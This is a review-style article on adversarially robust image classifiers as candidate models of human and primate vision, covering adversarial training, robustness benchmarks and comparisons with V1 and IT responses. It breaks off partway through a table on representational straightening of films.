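# Adversarially robust vision models as models of human and primate perception

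## Adversarial robustness and how vision models are compared with brains

Adversarially robust vision models are image-recognition networks that usually give the same answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool them. Ordinary networks can name a different object after a change too small for a person to notice, and engineers built robust networks to fix this weakness. Neuroscientists and psychologists then adopted them as candidate models of how people and other primates see, because several studies found them closer to primate vision than ordinary networks are. Other studies found no improvement, or found that a large gap remains between robust networks and primate vision.

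Deep neural networks became candidate models of vision because they became good at recognizing objects. A network consists of layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. In 2012, a network named AlexNet sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best system. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recount in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that results like this led vision scientists to propose networks as models of core object recognition, the fast and seemingly effortless naming of an object in view.

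### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network f classified correctly and, for each image x, searched for the smallest change r that would produce a wrong label l of their choosing, so that f(x + r) = l. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

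Random changes have a much weaker effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet a network still classified about half correctly. Targeted changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

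*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to the weighted sums that a network's units compute. Suppose an attacker changes each of a unit's n inputs by a tiny amount ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

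This vulnerability was a problem for anyone using these networks as models of human vision. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that researchers had been using the distance between two images inside a network to approximate how different the images look to a person. That approximation fails badly if the network can put two images that look identical in different categories. Wichmann and Geirhos illustrate the same problem with a photograph of bananas. Changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range makes a standard network (a ResNet-50) classify the photograph as "African crocodile", and they conjecture that no change so small could cause a person to make such an error. They take the vulnerability as evidence that networks and people process images in substantially different ways, although other experiments have found that small targeted changes can affect primates too.

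### Perturbation budgets

The word "slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring the size of that change. Two norms are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: square the change to every value, add up the squares and take the square root.

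*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) describes an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 as the most popular choice for ImageNet. A digital image stores the red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so under this budget each number can change by up to 4. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 116 to 124. All 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image can change at once, and each can go up or down independently of the others.

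An ℓ2 budget permits a different set of changes. On the 0-to-1 scale, moving every value by four steps gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes tests with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which rules out that change. But this budget would allow four values to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stayed the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A statement that a model is robust therefore means little without both the norm and the budget, and neither norm measures what people notice.

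### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by the worst small changes that can be found for each one. From here on, "robust model" means a network trained this way, and "standard model" means one trained on unaltered images.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label. Adversarial training does the same, except that the loss comes from an altered image. *Auto-ART* (2026), which includes a review of the literature on robustness, credits Madry and colleagues with the now-standard formulation as a min-max problem:

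min over θ of the sum, over all training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image and L the loss. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

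No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* uses a budget of 4/255 and five rounds of 2/255 each. For example, one training step with these settings might start with a photograph labeled "dog".

1. With the weights held fixed, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, this shows whether a small increase would make the network more wrong or less.
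2. The program moves every value by two steps in the harmful direction.
3. If a value has gone beyond the budget, the program puts it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. The program runs the altered image through the network, computes a new gradient, and repeats the move and the projection until it has done five rounds.
5. Only now do the weights change. The program computes the loss on the final altered image, still with the label "dog", and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

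Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the gradient pushes it upward in each round. It goes to 122, then 124, then 126, which exceeds the limit, so the program returns it to 124. If the gradient changes sign in the fourth round, the value drops to 122. With an ℓ2 budget, the program instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole change whenever it grows longer than ε. In practice, the program does this for a batch of images at once. It restarts the search for the next batch because the network has changed and its weak points may have moved.

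Adversarial training works because it searches for image changes that cause errors. In an early version with a single gradient step, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on adversarial handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of the same maximum size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. The search also slows training. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as a standard one.

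PGD may not find the most damaging change to an image, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Researchers therefore usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.

### How robust the best models are

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models tested with AutoAttack. The table below combines some of their ImageNet results with two from elsewhere. The Swin-L figures of 79.7% and 62.3% come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Reznik's team took them from ARES, a collection of robust models and test results, and confirmed them on the same images. Swin-L and ViT-g/14 are transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

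| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.5% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, robust (2020) | 64.0% | 35.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| Swin-L, robust, top of the RobustBench table | 78.6% | 59.7% | Croce and colleagues |
| Swin-L, robust, ARES figures on 1,000 images | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
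| ViT-g/14, robust (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The gap between the two Swin-L rows is smaller than it appears. Reznik and colleagues loaded their Swin-L from RobustBench but tested it on 1,000 images, where chance alone moves a score by a point or two, while RobustBench uses 5,000. Published figures for a single model can also differ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.1% for a modified Swin-L that RobustBench lists at 58.9%. The best models in RobustBench's ranking score roughly 60%, and the newest of them, by Bunzel's count, dates from 2024. The ViT-g/14 is not in that ranking. It has about a billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained it on more than a billion images from the web, so a good deal of its lead comes from scale.

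This is a large improvement on zero, but even the ViT-g/14 still loses 13 percentage points of accuracy to changes of four steps per value. Robust models also tend to be worse at recognizing unaltered images. Across 30 robust ImageNet models, Bunzel found that accuracy on these images averaged 8.5 points below that of a standard model with the same architecture, and was barely above it in the best case.

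Robustness within one budget also doesn't guarantee robustness in general. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a robust ConvNeXt-B keeps 55.8% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against, but 44.7% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2. Croce and colleagues report a more striking case. On small CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, a standard model was 74.4% accurate, while three robust models scored between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over many kinds of image corruption, but the fog result is poor for a supposed model of human vision.

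### The ventral stream and encoding models

To compare networks with primate brains on object recognition, researchers look mainly at the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from the back of the brain forward along its underside. Signals from the eyes pass through a relay deep in the brain to area V1, then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 typically respond to edges at a particular angle in a small patch of the scene. Further along, neurons respond to larger patches and more complicated shapes, and many IT neurons keep preferring the same object when it moves or changes size. The chain is a simplification, since many connections run backwards or skip a stage.

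The layers of a network also progress from simple local features to something closer to object categories, which suggests comparing networks with brains stage by stage. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an influential study by Yamins and colleagues that used 64 computer-generated objects, pasted onto natural backgrounds and seen from varying angles. The better a network was at recognising the objects, the better it tended to predict the firing of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

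The usual tool for such predictions is an encoding model: a network layer plus a fitted linear readout that predicts the responses of neurons or brain regions. Suppose that an experimenter shows a monkey 1,000 photographs, 30 times each, while recording from one neuron in IT. Averaging over the repeats gives one response per photograph. The experimenter then runs the same photographs through a network and reads out the activity of, say, 2,000 units in one layer. The prediction for a photograph x is a weighted sum of those activities:

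predicted response(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + w₂₀₀₀a₂₀₀₀(x) + b

The experimenter leaves the network unchanged and fits only the readout (the weights w and the constant b), using perhaps 800 of the photographs. With more units than photographs, many readouts would fit perfectly, so the fitting procedure penalizes large weights or applies a similar constraint. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the remaining 200 photographs, which were not used in the fit. The experimenter repeats the procedure for other neurons and layers. With brain scans instead of electrodes, the same method predicts the signal at each small volume of brain tissue.

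No model can reach a correlation of 1 with neural recordings, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the variability in the brain or human data. To estimate it, experimenters can split the 30 repeats into two halves, average each, and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is 0.47, a standard correction for using only half the data in each set raises it to 0.64, which is the reliability of the full average. A perfect model would then correlate with the recordings at √0.64 = 0.8, and a network that scores 0.6 has reached 75% of the ceiling. Some studies instead report the share of explainable variance, which for the same network is 0.36/0.64, or 56%, so percentages from different studies are not always comparable. For behaviour, Reznik and colleagues estimate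 a ceiling for category judgements from how far people agree with one another.

A high score is weaker evidence than it may seem. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish models that predict data from models that explain how the data come about, and they hold that current networks, at best, only predict. The readout can also rely on the features that happen to match a neuron and give almost no weight to the rest, so two networks with very different internals can get similar scores. And if the held-out images are ordinary photographs, the test leaves out the altered images on which standard and robust models differ most.

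Adversarial training uses the usual images and category labels, with no brain recordings, and adds only the requirement that a network's outputs stay stable under small changes to the images. Some argue that this requirement should push a network towards the features people use, but a network could also meet it in a way unlike primate vision. Does removing a network's sensitivity to small image changes also remove its other differences from human vision?

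## Why robust training might make a model see more as people do

The argument that robust training should bring a network closer to human vision dates from 2018 and 2019. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, mainly wanted to explain why robust networks lose accuracy on unaltered images, and they presented a closer match to human perception as an unexpected benefit. A year later, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, made that benefit their main subject. The argument has four steps:

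1. People ignore tiny changes to an image.
2. A model that reacts to such changes must be using features of the image that people do not use.
3. Adversarial training stops the model from relying on those features.
4. The features that remain are closer to the ones people use.

Tsipras and colleagues expected people to ignore tiny changes to an image but did not test this. Their reason was that researchers keep the changes small enough that a person should not notice them, although experiments on monkeys and people complicate this. Their argument does not rely on brain data, whereas other theoretical arguments start from neural recordings, one from a power law in neural responses and another from the regression that links networks to neurons.

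### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues used a small artificial problem to show how adversarial training can change the features a classifier relies on. They did not specify sizes for the problem, but the numbers below satisfy the conditions of their theorems.

A classifier has to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time and −y the rest of the time, so its size is always 1. There are also 1,600 weak features, each a random number with mean 0.1 × y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches y only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,600 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√1600 = 0.025. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches y about 99.997% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the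 weak features.

Now suppose an attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.2, which is only a fifth of the normal spread of any one weak feature. The attacker moves each weak feature against the label, so its mean goes from 0.1 × y to −0.1 × y, and their average is wrong 99.997% of the time. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.8 when it is right, but it keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 90% accurate.

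Tsipras and colleagues proved that high accuracy on unaltered data limits a classifier's accuracy under this attack. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an accuracy of 1 − δ on unaltered data can have an accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 0.9, the limit is 9δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can reach at most 9% under attack, and one that is 95% accurate can reach at most 45%. More training data would not raise the limit, because it holds for every classifier. They also proved that standard training gives a simple linear classifier more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one, while adversarial training gives it 90% in both cases.

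This fits the loss of accuracy in real robust models, which averaged 8.5 points in Bunzel's comparison. The example also shows how adversarial training could make a network drop features that are useful but easy to disturb. However, the strong feature in the example need not be one that a person would use.

### Do standard models use features that people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for features of this kind in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

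E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the example above, the strong feature scores 0.8 before the attack and 0.6 after it. Each weak feature drops from 0.1 to −0.1, so it is useful but not robust.

To find out whether such features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They took images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and picked a random target class for each. If an image showed a dog and the target was "cat", they altered it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%.

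In a harsher version, all the images in a class were reassigned to the same other class, so a network that learned from the visible objects would fail the test. The new network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are hard to explain unless the small alterations carry real class information that people do not see.

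Not every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an altered image barely affects the copies, the attack probably exploits a flaw in one network rather than a pattern in the data. They call these cases adversarial bugs. When changes were limited to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a standard network moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. At 8/255, almost none did. The distinction matters because removing bugs gives no reason to expect more human-like features. Adversarial training also made the features themselves harder to disturb, raising the average ℓ∞ change needed from about 3/255 to 13/255.

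It is also doubtful that robust and non-robust features are separate things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that both rely on the same underlying patterns. One of Crawford's experiments also suggests this. Using a method from Ilyas and colleagues, her team altered the training images to keep mainly the features of a robust network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Under attack at 3/255, the new network was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. The team concluded that the new network had rebuilt non-robust features from images meant to contain only robust ones.

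Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up to a strong false signal. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence for ImageNet networks is indirect. A tool that separates activations into individual features worked better on robust models.

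If Gorton and Lewis are right, a standard network might already have many of the features people use, but store them in a way that small changes to an image can disturb. This sensitivity would then be weak evidence that the network's features are unlike people's.

### Meaningful gradients and rebuilt images

The first evidence that robust networks resemble human vision came from images of their gradients and of attacks on them. Tsipras and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss, the same gradient that PGD follows, and displayed it as an image. It looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other recognizable parts of the object for robust ones. They also ran attacks with budgets much larger than those used in training. These attacks produced noisy versions of the original picture for standard networks, but for robust networks they often produced an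 image that looked like a member of another class.

Engstrom and colleagues then tried to rebuild images from a network's features. They ran a target photograph through a ResNet-50 and recorded the activations in the last layer before classification. They took a different photograph, or random noise, and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps to bring its activations as close as possible to the target's. With a standard network, the result often still looked like the starting image, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With a robust network, the result resembled the target, even when the target was an artificial pattern or came from a class absent from the training set.

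The robust network was trained to resist image changes of up to 3 in ℓ2 norm, but it also resisted much larger ones. Even when the change to the starting image was limited, the standard network's activations could be matched closely to the target's. In the robust network, a close match was possible only when the limit was far above 3. Robust training also reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, to 57.9% from the standard network's 76.1%.

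These results lend some support to the view that robust training produces more human-like features, because the training objective did not guarantee any of these results. But they are based on how example pictures look, and experiments with groups of observers came later.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation based on the geometry of images. Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, so natural photographs fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. They treat this region as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change to a photograph can then be split into a part that moves along the surface, towards other plausible photographs, and a part that moves off it.

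For a small change u, a model's output moves by about g · u, where g is the gradient. If u is random noise of equal strength in every direction, the average squared movement is proportional to ‖g‖², and the off-surface part of the noise contributes an amount proportional to ‖g_off‖². The share of the model's sensitivity that comes from leaving the surface is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This is also the part of the gradient that points off the surface. If a model is insensitive to off-surface changes, its gradient must therefore run along the surface, where changes look like differences between real images.

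Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in all directions, so it is not obvious why it should reduce off-surface sensitivity most. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, but can give up the rest without doing worse on its training images. They did not prove this rigorously, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 support it. As they strengthened the robust training, off-surface sensitivity fell first. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

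They also measured how meaningful the gradients were instead of judging them by eye. They compared the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of which pixel changes would make an image more typical of real images. (A diffusion model is a type of image generator.) As robustness increased, the gradients became more similar to this estimate up to an intermediate level of robustness, then less similar. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks also have meaningful gradients in face recognition, where the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

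This theory helps explain the gradients, but it also weakens them as evidence about human vision. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier for a set of images would have gradients confined to the parts that carry information about the label. A robust network's gradients could look meaningful because the network is closer to that ideal, whether or not it works anything like a person. They also scored similarity using another network, AlexNet, rather than human judgements.

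### Beyond the perturbation budget

Another claim is that the features that remain after robust training are closer to the ones people use. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed adversarial training in a simple case where the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points. With standard training, the model learns from the data how to measure distance. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget blends this learned measure with ordinary straight-line distance, which gets more weight as the budget grows. Human perception influences the training only through the researcher's choice of norm and budget.

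The training objective also covers only natural images and slightly altered versions of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how networks classify other images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as cat, with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this to collect a sample of the images that the network classifies as cats, and estimated the number of directions in which these images vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The images that a standard network assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class.

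Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower counts. But even the most robust networks had counts far above those of natural photographs, and they showed signs of agreement with human perception only for the classes with the lowest counts. Comparing the networks with photographs probably overstates how far they are from people, who also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures. However, Reznik and colleagues tested people directly on synthetic images and also found that robust models' category boundaries differ from people's.

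### Ignoring changes that people notice

A model can also be too stable, giving the same answer after a change that alters what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such changes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They note that no simple norm matches human perception. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognize. A model that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, but making it sensitive to such changes may also make it react to harmless noise.

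Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because networks can withstand large changes to these images. For each digit, a program found a similar image of a different digit and made the original more like it, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

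The table shows how often three networks agreed with people on unaltered digits and on altered digits that people now read differently.

| Network | Unaltered digits | Changed digits, budget 0.3 | Changed digits, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Robust, trained with ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Robust, trained with ℓ2 budget 2 | 99% | 5% | 19% |

The standard network did poorly, but both robust ones did much worse. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it was based on the original label, even when the change made people see a different digit.

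A network can ignore such changes and still score 99% on ordinary digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to features that are robust and predictive in a particular dataset but have little to do with the task. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4, but people don't read digits by counting bright pixels. A feature can therefore survive adversarial training without being human-like. When the team also shifted and rotated the training digits, robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than a standard network.

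It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is far smaller than 0.3, and Engstrom's ℓ2 budget of 3 is well below the change of 19 that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. But smaller changes are enough to transform small objects, and on MNIST even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were worse than a standard network at detecting the larger changes.

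Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that Engstrom's results seem to conflict with theirs, since images that look different to people also have different activations in a robust network. They explain that their own experiments measure the final label after a limited change, while Engstrom's measure the layer before it. A robust network can give a 3 and a 5 the same label even though their activations differ, and encoding models of the brain use the activations.

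## Predicting the visual cortex's responses to fixed sets of images

Researchers usually fit and test encoding models on one fixed set of images. On this test, robust networks predict V1 responses better than standard networks do. The advantage shrinks in later areas, and by one recent measure, there is none in V4 and IT.

### How neural activity spreads across dimensions

Part of the interest in V1 comes from a theory that links robustness to the way a population of neurons spreads its activity. Suppose an experimenter records 10,000 neurons while an animal views thousands of photographs. Each photograph produces 10,000 responses, which together define a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. The list of variances,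 from largest to smallest, is called the eigenspectrum. It often follows a power law, in which the variance of the nth direction is

λ_n ∝ n^−α

The variance falls faster when the exponent α is larger. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) found an exponent of about 1 in awake mice, so the 100th direction had roughly a tenth of the variance of the 10th. Natural images also have a power law, but the one in the neural responses remained when the team removed the power law from the images.

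Early directions reflect coarse features of the images and later ones reflect fine detail, so a lower α means that more of the activity reflects fine detail. With 10,000 dimensions, the directions after the first 100 account for about 7% of the variance if α is 1.5, 47% if it is 1 and 91% if it is 0.5.

Stringer and colleagues proved that the variance must fall at least about as fast as 1/n if small changes to an image are to have only small effects on the population. A simple case shows why. Suppose that the images differ only in the angle of a bar, and that the nth direction of the activity rises and falls about n times as the bar turns full circle. The height of this wave is proportional to √λ_n and its slope to n√λ_n. Adding up the squared slopes gives the population's total sensitivity to a small turn of the bar:

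Σ n²λ_n ∝ Σ n^(2−α)

With unlimited dimensions, this sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. If the images vary in d independent ways instead of one, the waves can spread over d directions, and the nth wave needs to rise and fall only about n^(1/d) times. The condition then becomes α > 1 + 2/d. Natural images vary in many ways, so d is large and the lower limit on α is close to 1.

Below that limit, a tiny change to an image could cause a huge change in the response, which loosely resembles standard networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. But a real network has a finite number of units, so its sensitivity is always finite. The theory also concerns the size of the change in the response, while an adversarial example has to push the response across a category boundary.

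### Robust networks and macaque V1

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, tested whether the power law holds in monkeys and whether robust networks come closer to it. They analyzed existing recordings of 166 V1 neurons from two macaques, using responses to 6,250 images shown for 60 milliseconds each. A fifth of the images were natural scenes, and the rest were synthetic images that matched the statistics of natural ones.

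Noise in the recordings would add false variance to the later directions. To avoid this, the team found the directions in one half of the repeated presentations, then counted only the variance along them that reappeared in the other half. The exponent was slightly above 1, as in mice. This estimate is less certain than the one for mice, which came from about 10,000 neurons.

The team then computed exponents for standard and robust versions of two networks from their activations to 2,816 ImageNet photographs. The robust ResNet-50 was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the robust ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.5/255. Both robust versions had higher exponents than their standard counterparts across layers, but the difference was small, and all the exponents were well below 1.

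A low exponent suggests that much of a network's activity represents fine detail. Kong and colleagues checked this by showing the networks 1,000 striped patches that varied in angle, position and spatial frequency (how closely the stripes are packed). For each unit in the layer that best predicted V1, they recorded the frequency that produced the strongest response. They compared the results with older measurements of 101 macaque neurons, of which 76 preferred between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree of visual angle and only four preferred 8 or more.

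Standard and robust networks both had far too many units that preferred the finest stripes, but robust ones had fewer. On a score where 1 means an identical distribution of preferences, robust training modestly raised ResNet-50's score from 0.763 to 0.817 and ResNet-18's from 0.771 to 0.790. When the team repeatedly sampled 150 units at random to imitate a recording experiment, each score had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

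Robust versions of both networks also predicted the V1 neurons significantly better. To see whether this held more widely, the team compared 40 networks, 26 standard and 14 trained for robustness. One of the 14 was trained with a penalty on its gradients instead of with altered images. The table shows the correlations between the measures across the 40 networks for two ways of fitting the readout from network to neurons.

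| Measures compared | Partial least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack and prediction of V1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy under attack and V1-like frequency preferences | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| V1-like frequency preferences and prediction of V1 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy under attack and exponent α | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The link between robustness and V1 prediction is fairly strong and also holds under a different method. Dapello and colleagues had already seen it in other recordings, which led them to build VOneNet, a network whose first stage imitates V1. The link with the exponent α is weak, and it is no longer statistically significant under ridge regression. α generally rises when the same architecture is trained to be robust, but it is a poor indicator of which of two different architectures is more robust.

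The attacks in this comparison had an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/1020, a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, because larger attacks would have reduced most of the standard networks to guessing. V1 prediction stopped improving once the ℓ2 training budget reached 0.5, a sixth of the robust ResNet-50's budget, so the much greater robustness that engineers want doesn't improve it further. Kong and colleagues suggest that V1 resists small changes partly by ignoring very fine detail. Adversarial training with a small budget may be enough to make a network do the same.

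### Does a V1-like spectrum make a network robust?

The networks in Kong's comparison differ in many ways besides their exponents. Nassar and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, ran a more direct test by forcing networks to have a 1/n spectrum. They trained small networks on MNIST digits without any adversarial examples and added a penalty for each direction from the 10th onward. If γ_n is the variance that the 1/n law requires, the penalty grows with

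(λ_n/γ_n − 1)² + max(0, λ_n/γ_n − 1)

The first term penalizes any departure from the law. The second adds a further penalty when the variance is too large, because the danger comes from a spectrum that falls too slowly.

In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty produced a spectrum close to 1/n and made the network significantly more robust, though still far less robust than networks trained with the best methods of the time. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, a 1/n spectrum in the last layer alone did not improve robustness, but applying the penalty to every layer did. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, applying the penalty to the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

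In another experiment, giving the middle layer of a fully connected network a flat spectrum, with equal variance in every direction, made the network less robust. Restoring the 1/n law in the last layer did not make it robust again, so the last layer's spectrum can't fully explain robustness.

Training that directly penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image made the networks even more robust, but did not give them 1/n spectra. A 1/n spectrum can therefore help a network resist attacks, but isn't necessary for robustness. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) adds some evidence that spectra matter. It compares ordinary training with a layer-by-layer method, and attributes the weaker robustness of ordinary training to spectra whose later variances fall too slowly.

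Neuroscientists have since questioned both the measurement and the theory. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow estimated the spectrum of mouse V1 with a new method for noisy data. They found that a power law with two exponents fit better than one with a single exponent, and that the later variances fall faster than earlier work suggested. If so, mouse V1 is smoother than a 1/n law implies, and standard networks are even further from matching mouse V1.

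Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, challenge the explanation for the limit. They analyzed Fisher information, which measures how precisely a stimulus can be recovered from noisy responses, and proved that a large population of neurons still encodes its input well when its responses are extremely sensitive. In their account, the power law is the best compromise between carrying information and saving energy. Their proof concerns noise rather than adversarial attacks, so it does not show that a very sensitive network would be safe from adversarial examples. But it does mean that robustness may not be the reason for the exponent measured in V1. The observation that robust networks predict V1 better does not depend on whether the theory is right.

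### Straighter paths for natural films

Robust networks also resemble V1 in how they represent films, although their training uses only still images. Each frame of a film is a point in a space of pixel values, and the whole film traces a path through that space. The path is usually very crooked, even when the scene changes smoothly. A network layer or a population of neurons turns each frame into a new point x_t, and so traces a path of its own. To measure how crooked a path is, researchers take the step between successive frames,

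v_t = x_t − x_(t−1)

and compute the angle between each step and the next:

c_t = arccos[ v_t · v_(t+1) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_(t+1)‖) ]

A straight path has an angle of 0° throughout. A system with straight paths could predict the next frame by continuing in the same direction. Hénaff and colleagues estimated in 2019 that human perception straightens natural films relative to their pixels, and in 2021 they also found straightening in macaque V1. The angle fell by about 30° for perception and 10° for V1. Standard networks showed almost no straightening.

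Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, showed the same films to several versions of ResNet-50. Some were adversarially robust, and others had been trained on images with random noise added. The table gives each network's average change in angle over the 11 films and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. A negative change means that the path is straighter in the network than in the pixels.

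| ResNet-50 version | Accuracy | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | +4° |
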